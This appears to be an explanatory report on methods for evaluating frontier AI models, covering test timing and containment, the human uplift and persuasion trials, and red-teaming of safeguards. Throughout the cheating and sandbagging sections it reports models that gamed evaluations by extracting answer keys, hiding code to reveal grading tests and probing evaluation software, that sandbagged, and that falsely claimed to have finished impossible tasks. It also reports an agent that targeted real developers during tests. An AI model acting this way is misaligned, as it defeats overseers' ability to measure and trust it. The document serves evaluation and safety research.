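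Testing on fixed dates can miss a large improvement between tests. Testing whenever training compute grows by a set amount catches big new models but can miss gains from further training or a better harness. In its first year, AISI used training compute to help pick which systems to test, and acknowledged that this could overlook some. A developer can combine the two by testing at the next fixed date or the set increase in compute, whichever comes first, and again after any major change to the tools.

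The timing of release matters less than it used to, because some risks appear before it. A company's staff may use a new model for months before customers can, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". AISI says that it doesn't want to impose requirements and will work with developers on better practices. If AISI is right about when the risks emerge, evaluators need access to versions of a model during training, and they need to test it at least once before staff connect it to internal systems.

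Early tests need strong containment, and a containment failure can stop the testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 targeted real developers during tests in July, an incident AISI disclosed in August. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. By then it had restricted the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. For at least a month, the British government's main testing body couldn't run its highest-risk cyber evaluations, while developers continued to release new models.

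## Check whether the model cheated or recognised the test

An agent that steps outside the bounds of a test, as Mythos 5 did in July, creates a security problem and may also produce a misleading score. An evaluator has to check how the model got any score before relying on it.

### Tell four distortions apart

| Distortion | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The model gets credit by a route the designers didn't intend or had forbidden | Too high |
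| Contamination | The model saw the answers in training or can find them online | Too high |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises that it is being tested | None if it behaves as usual; otherwise up or down |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | Too low |

The worst distortion depends on the claim. If a developer claims its model can't attack a company network, sandbagging could make a false claim look true, while cheating would more likely cause a false alarm. If it claims the model can be trusted to do safety research, cheating is the greater danger, because people may accept work the model only appeared to do.

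Test recognition, contamination and cheating can also occur together. In March 2026 Anthropic reported on a run of BrowseComp, a test of web research, with Claude Opus 4.6. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, the model noticed that the questions were far more specific than a normal user's and guessed which benchmark they came from. This led it to the answer key, which it used to cheat.

Contamination is the easiest of the four to prevent. OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before attempting it. Evaluators should also search the test environment for answers. A coding task, for example, may come with the project's history, which may contain the correct fix.

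### Look for cheating in the transcripts

In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own capture-the-flag tests. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Nobody had prompted the models to do this.

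All five models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 5.7% to 10.6% for Mythos Preview, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between those two. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

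These rates cover only the attempted cheating that AISI detected. A language model monitor read every transcript and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had already found to see how much it missed. It misses some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Staff also read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but the monitor and the staff could both have missed some.

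Asking the models was much less reliable. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted to an action but said it was permitted, which may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. Clear rules therefore make a test fairer and make it easier to judge whether an agent broke them.

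Some cheating is a sign of a faulty task. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for other ways in until it triggered a security alert. Evaluators should confirm that a person can solve each task by the intended route. If the task can't be solved that way, the result doesn't measure the model's ability, even when the model fails without cheating.

### Decide how to score a run in which the model cheated

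An evaluator that finds cheating still has to decide how to count those runs. METR faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

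METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The middle column below shows how they differ, using an invented set of ten runs with four honest successes, three honest failures and three successes by cheating.

| How to count cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 4 of 10, or 40% | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 4 of 7, or 57% | About 71 hours |
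| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | More than 270 hours |

If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 40% to 70%, its time horizon becomes nearly nine times as long, assuming a curve as shallow as the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, but this could be too low because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the result is far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating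 that METR missed would count as success under all three rules.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This inference is reasonable but weaker than a measurement, because the trend can't reveal a sudden jump and some of the evidence came from the developer.

An earlier model, GPT-5.4, shows that cheating can matter even when the result stays within the range of the test. It first appeared to have a horizon of roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, reviewers then found that some successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that correction equals four to five months of progress. If a developer had agreed to strengthen its protections at 10 hours, the correction would have reversed the decision about whether to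 strengthen them.

Evaluators should choose a scoring rule before the test and also publish the results under the alternative rules. When a few important tasks decide the outcome, it is better to close the loophole and rerun those tasks. Evaluators should also report how the model cheated, because the method may reveal a relevant skill. An agent that breaks into the grading software instead of completing the assigned attack has still shown some skill at breaking into software.

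### Test for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to spot in a transcript, because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. Evaluators can test for it by giving the model a reason to do badly and seeing whether its score falls. Apollo Research did this before GPT-5.5's release, using a scenario that indicated to the model that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block the release.

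According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two of Apollo's tests, with or without an incentive to do badly. On a third, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag (deliberately underperform) on any of these tests.

However, in 52% of the samples with the incentive on the third test, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. In some of these samples, the reasoning named sandbagging as the subject of the test. No samples in the comparison condition, which had no incentive, showed such signs, so the incentive itself probably led the model to recognise the test. A model trying to hide its abilities might answer well on an obvious sandbagging test but badly on a weapons test that gave no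 sign of checking its honesty.

GPT-5.5 also answered well when it gave no clear sign of knowing it was being tested. It got only 0.4% of all answers wrong, so even if every mistake came from the 48% of samples without such signs, it was right in more than 99% of those samples. Apollo's result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag on these questions, but much weaker evidence about other tests, partly because the model may recognise a test without saying so. The result also doesn't show that the model was honest in general. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

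If a model recognises tests often enough, an evaluator may decide not to draw a conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

### Read the reasoning, but don't rely on it

Apollo could count signs of awareness only because it had access to the model's reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces before it answers. Without the traces, Apollo would have seen only the near-perfect scores. OpenAI says Apollo and METR have used such access in its evaluations since GPT-5.

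Reasoning traces have large gaps, though. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases AISI examined, because the model sets how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

Developers can also make the traces less informative. If they penalise a model for writing that it wants to cheat, it may stop writing this but keep cheating. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the reasoning. It also found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse too. By the same logic, METR might worry more about a later model that showed less misbehaviour, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

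Researchers can search a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic used a method that translates activations into words and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive coding. It found them in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

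*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal and stated awareness of being tested in six open-weight models. It used a linear probe, a simple formula that scores each prompt from the model's internal activations. In every model, the best probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores barely predicted which answers showed any. Reading the answers alone would therefore have missed most of what the probe detected.

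The probe may not have picked up awareness. The real prompts came from user chats and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the two sets also differed in format and subject. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment that controlled for format. The best open model's figure was only 62%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 64% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Some of what looks like awareness in these smaller models may just be a reaction to the layout of a benchmark question.

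### Run the same task with and without the signs of a test

Evaluators can check more directly by giving the model the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Any difference in behaviour measures how much looking like a test distorts the result, even if the evaluator doesn't know what the model noticed. Outsiders can do this with ordinary access to the model, but they usually need the developer's help to read its activations.

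Vishwarupe and colleagues set out a procedure for this called TRACE. The evaluator first writes down the exact claim, then builds the realistic version of the test and asks people who don't know which is which to tell the two apart. The same version of the model attempts both, and the evaluator scores them by the same rules. The evaluator then removes suspected clues one at a time, such as an unusually tidy file system, to see which of them changes the model's behaviour. Finally, the evaluator rewrites the claim to fit the results.

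Building a convincing version of the test is the hardest part, because a model may notice signs of testing that people miss. Sometimes the fix is simple. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that deleting instructions to reflect on its own thinking was enough to remove a model's awareness of the test, even in capable models. It also reports that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was.

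Studying rare behaviours also takes many runs. If an agent breaks into a locked server in 5% of runs that look like tests and 10% of runs that look real, the evaluator needs about 435 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is affordable for short tasks but not for attacks that cost $85 a run.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can instead try to directly reduce its awareness that it is being tested. In a method called steering, they find the direction in the activations that separates test prompts from real ones, then push the activations away from the test side while the model works. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the model then mentioned less often that it was being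 tested and misbehaved more often, as one would expect if its awareness had been holding the misbehaviour back.

Steering can also damage a model. When Heidari and colleagues steered too strongly, one of their models returned empty answers. Steering towards the test-like side made models mention tests more often, but steering away didn't consistently reduce these mentions, partly because they were already rare. An evaluator should check that the steered model can still do harmless tasks, and should compare the results with equally strong steering in random directions. If the model misbehaves just as often after random steering, the loss of test awareness doesn't explain the misbehaviour.

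### Train the model to recover hidden ability

None of these checks shows what a sandbagging model could really do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested ways to find out. Their red team prepared five models, and their blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

The red team trained two of the five models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of these sandbagging models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, to prove that it still had the ability. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

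In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

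| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and changing prompts | Failed when the red team had trained a model to imitate a weaker one |
| Probes for deception | Gave correct warnings about one sandbagging model, but the odd habits caused false alarms |
| Training on a correct example from the same test | Restored full performance in all the sandbagging models, but sometimes improved normal ones too |
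| Training on examples from other tests, or training against refusals | Didn't reliably reveal or remove sandbagging |

The training that worked needed only one correct example. It was a poor way to identify sandbagging, because a normal model may also improve with practice. But an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do doesn't need to know why its score rose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

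To use this method, the evaluator needs permission to train the model and a correct example from the same kind of test. Such an example is easy to get for multiple-choice questions but hard to get for a 32-step attack that few people could complete. The training should also exclude the tasks used for the final score.

The researchers warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that chose to hide its abilities. The game may have been too hard in other ways, because the red team trained the models directly to hide their abilities. The models therefore never had to reason about hiding them in writing, where a monitor might have caught it. The results are also too few to give a reliable detection rate, since they come from one blue team and only ten models across the practice and final games.

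### Work out which claims survive

*The Evaluation Differential*, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, argues that evaluators should narrow their claims when a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. The differential is the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. Averaging more results can't reveal this difference. Suppose one model always follows a safety rule in tests and never in real use, while another follows it half the time in both. If equal numbers of test and real-use results were pooled, both models would score 50%.

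How much of a claim survives depends on what it says.

| Claim | What survives if the model behaves differently in tests |
|---|---|
| The model completed this attack in the test | The whole claim, for the test conditions |
| The model breaks the rule no more often in use than in the test | The whole claim, if there is evidence that the test makes rule-breaking more likely |
| The model breaks the rule in 5% of tasks | At most a range or a one-sided limit |
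| The model breaks the rule in fewer than 10% of tasks | Possibly nothing, even if it passed the test |
| Any claim for which nobody can build a realistic version of the test | A weakened claim, until someone finds a way to check it |

For a claim about a limit, the evaluator can ask how large a difference would overturn it and whether a difference that large is plausible. In the earlier scheming example, where the rate in tests was 5% and the limit was 10%, a difference of more than 5 percentage points would overturn the claim.

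The first row of the table should also require the evaluator to rule out cheating before relying on a claim about what the model can do under the test's conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that Opus 4.6's result on BrowseComp still supports such a claim. But on the questions where the model used the answer key, it showed that it could find an answer key, which isn't the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

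The strongest objection to narrowing claims in this way is that a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites three studies as evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that believing they were observed changed models' compliance with requests by more than 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. The third study found that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests. If that holds generally, recognition casts less doubt on the result of a hacking test than on the result of an honesty test.

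Other experiments did find an effect. When OpenAI and Apollo trained models to scheme less, covert behaviour fell in tests but awareness of being tested rose. Suppressing the reasoning about tests brought some of the covert behaviour back, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, research by AISI and the company Goodfire found that stated awareness makes newer open-weight models look safer than they are. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer, though. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the effect of steering test awareness varied in both size and direction between models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, presenting harmful requests as hypothetical made models mention tests about twice as often, and models switched from refusing to complying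 about twice as often as the reverse.

The objection therefore holds for only some models, and an evaluator can't tell in advance which ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that recognising a test doesn't prove a model behaves differently, so they want evaluators to measure the difference. So far they have applied their procedure only to published incidents, none of which included a matched comparison with realistic use. They also warn that a developer who alone decides what counts as realistic could choose a version its model will pass. Even a small average effect could matter for rare and serious harms. If the failure rate were 1 percentage point higher in use than in the test, a million uses a day would produce 10,000 extra failures a day.

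## Measure effects that depend on people

Even when a model neither cheats nor holds back on a test, its score measures only what it can do alone. A person who wants to misuse the model has to know what to ask, recognise bad answers and act on the good ones. The effect of a persuasive message also depends on who receives it. Evaluators therefore need human subjects to measure the risks of misuse and persuasion.

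*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with what people achieved using them. Participants with little or no biology experience worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a model's score can overstate what its users will achieve. It can also understate it, since a patient user can ask follow-up questions and check one model's answer against another's. Only ten people took the written tests, so the results may not hold for novices in general.

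### Define uplift and design the comparison

Uplift is the extra success people achieve with AI help, but organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance, AISI reserves it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next. A report should also make clear whether uplift is a difference or a ratio. Rises from 5% to 10% and from 0.1% to 0.2% are both a factor of two, but the first is five percentage points and the second is 0.1.

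Evaluators usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign people to a group with AI or a control group without it, so that only the AI or chance can explain a difference in results.

- **Participants.** They should resemble the attackers in the threat model. A trial with biology students may overestimate what a complete beginner could do and says little about a team of experts.
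- **Control group.** It usually has the internet without AI, which is getting harder to arrange because search engines now include AI answers. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that participants may use AI at home. If AI raises success from 5% to 10% and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate rises to 6% and the measured uplift falls from five points to four.
- **Task.** The harmless stand-in has to be hard in the same ways as the dangerous task.
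- **Outcome.** The evaluator should define success before the trial starts, and should also record intermediate steps in case few people finish.
- **Blinding.** Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may lose heart. But the people who grade the work and analyse the data don't need to know who was in which group.
- **Model version.** A developer may update a model during the trial, so the evaluator should fix the version or record every change.

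Some trials would be unethical. An evaluator can't teach volunteers to make a weapon to see whether they succeed, or hide the risks of the work from them. Even a safe trial may produce results that would help an attacker, so someone has to decide what to publish.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a real biology laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

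Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group had the same online resources, but the researchers blocked AI tools on its devices and network. In the exit survey, only four people in this group said they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

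An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. Participants submitted their samples under codes, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected them. The people who assessed the samples and analysed the data didn't know who had used AI. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The tasks used non-pathogenic materials. An ethics board approved the trial, and an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts weighed the risks of publication.

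Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Other measures looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was larger and significant. That comparison is weaker evidence because the people who stayed in each group may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. Hong and colleagues also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more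 likely.

The researchers later fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

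Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can examine photographs of failed experiments. In the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed.

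### Work out how many people the trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10%.

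1. The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84.
2. The expression in square brackets is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.1375.
3. The difference between the rates is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025.
4. The result is 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | About 45 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
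| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 people per group. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial of about 150 people would have had 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks proved much harder than their pilots had suggested, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

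Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts for the core sequence were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The number of people needed also depends on the standard of proof. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. Such a test would need about 340 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. A two-sided test at that level would need about 730 people per group to detect the same rise.

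The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its organisers, writing for METR (2026). If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 860 people would cost about $10.7 million. The organiser says most costs are fixed, so the true figure would probably be lower. The organiser also considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

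A cheaper way to gain statistical power is to measure something that more people achieve. Recording how far each person gets provides information about everyone, including the 95% who never finish. But progress through the early steps may not matter if everyone gets stuck at the same later step. Larger pilots would also help, because evaluators could see how hard the tasks are before choosing a sample size.

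*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power. After trying out a test protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for these studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. They argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description can explain a result, as the findings on YouTube and unuploaded images do. But a developer with a capability threshold faces a yes-or-no decision about stronger protections, and a description of a few volunteers can't show whether AI doubles their chance of success.

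### Don't read "no significant difference" as "no uplift"

On the core sequence, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the data were compatible with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. AI could have greatly reduced novices' success rate or more than doubled it, and a trial of this size could easily have missed either effect.

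The interval makes very large effects unlikely. The trial is good evidence that, under these conditions, mid-2025 models were below a developer threshold of a tenfold increase in novices' success, but it can't settle whether they were below a threshold of a twofold increase. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a "positive trend" that was not statistically significant, which is more accurate than saying that AI didn't help.

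*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar outcome from a hacking trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people at different skill levels, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those attacks provided little evidence about uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills, but most uplift estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant.

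Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have given them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, although this difference wasn't significant either. Comparing only those who finish can also understate AI's benefit. If AI helps slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times lower the AI group's average speed.

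### Allow for the age of the models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to the organiser writing for METR. By November 2026, most of the models in the trial were well over a year old.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND have since examined the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice, including on work that needed only a computer. Wrong advice therefore contributed to some failures that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of these mistakes and gave better answers to badly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that later trials could find more uplift.

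The new analysis weakens the argument that the only barrier was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that argument were right, better models would make little difference. However, the analysis doesn't show that better advice would have been enough. Some of the people who received wrong advice might have failed at the next step anyway, and only another trial with people can show how many.

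The 2025 trial therefore supports a claim about novices using mid-2025 models in one laboratory. A developer shouldn't cite it as evidence that a late-2026 model is safe. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because users will become more skilled and other people will build tools around the models.

The organiser proposes in METR's post that trials be held about every six months and that evaluators use them to check the faster tests they run on each new model. This assumes that a developer can still strengthen safeguards after release, so it wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download. The post also calls for pilot trials with experts. These would be harder to run than novice trials because experts are scarce and success at original research is difficult to define.

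### Measure persuasion on the people being persuaded

In a persuasion trial, evaluators measure people's opinions before and after a conversation with an AI that tries to persuade them, and compare the change with that of a control group.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The study was a collaboration between AISI and several universities, and later appeared in *Science*. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and choosing a better prompt increased it by up to 27%. If a model normally shifted opinions by 8 points, a 51% gain would raise this to about 12. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less. An evaluator who tests only the standard chatbot could therefore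 underestimate what a well-resourced campaign could achieve.

The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

That study left open whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint that they later extended. They ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

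| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. They helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

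The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

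The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sum of money involved was trivial.

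Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, usually about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. They hadn't registered this follow-up in advance.

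The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas a real campaign first has to get people's attention. The conversations were written and between strangers, so a friend or a canvasser at the door might do better. The chat software also blocked pasted text, which may have slowed the human persuaders. The results are strong evidence that AI can out-persuade experts in a short written exchange. To estimate its effect on an election, an evaluator would also need to know how many voters would talk to it, how often, and what they would otherwise have read.

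### Test safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them

The results of safeguard tests also depend on people. Attackers adapt, and a determined expert may eventually get past almost any safeguard, so evaluators measure how long that takes.

Independent bodies ask specialists to get the protected system to answer a set of harmful requests, and record how many hours of work it takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for biological misuse. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a system's safeguards for a wide range of requests. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The comparison shows that developers can make misuse considerably harder, though two models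 are too few to establish a trend for the whole industry.

If the testers fail, the hours they spent give only a lower bound on the average time needed to defeat the safeguards. If testers find successful methods at a steady average rate, then by the same reasoning as the rule of three, 100 hours without a success would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above three per 100 hours. The average time could still be as short as 33 hours.

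Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they can. It also recommends separating the testers from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. According to the paper, researchers don't yet know how to convert difficulty of access into overall risk.

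*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how safeguards affect the risk of misuse. The developer first estimates how long it takes to cause the harm and how many people would be willing to spend that long. It then adds the time needed to defeat the safeguards, works out how many people would still persist, and compares the resulting risk with the existing risk.

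In this made-up example, causing the harm takes 600 hours without AI and 200 hours with an unprotected model. One person would persist for 600 hours, and the number of people who would persist doubles for every 100 hours saved.

| Situation | Total time needed | People who would persist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 600 hours | 1 |
| AI without safeguards | 200 hours | 16 |
| AI with safeguards that take 7 hours to defeat | 207 hours | About 15 |
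| AI with safeguards that take 200 hours to defeat | 400 hours | 4 |

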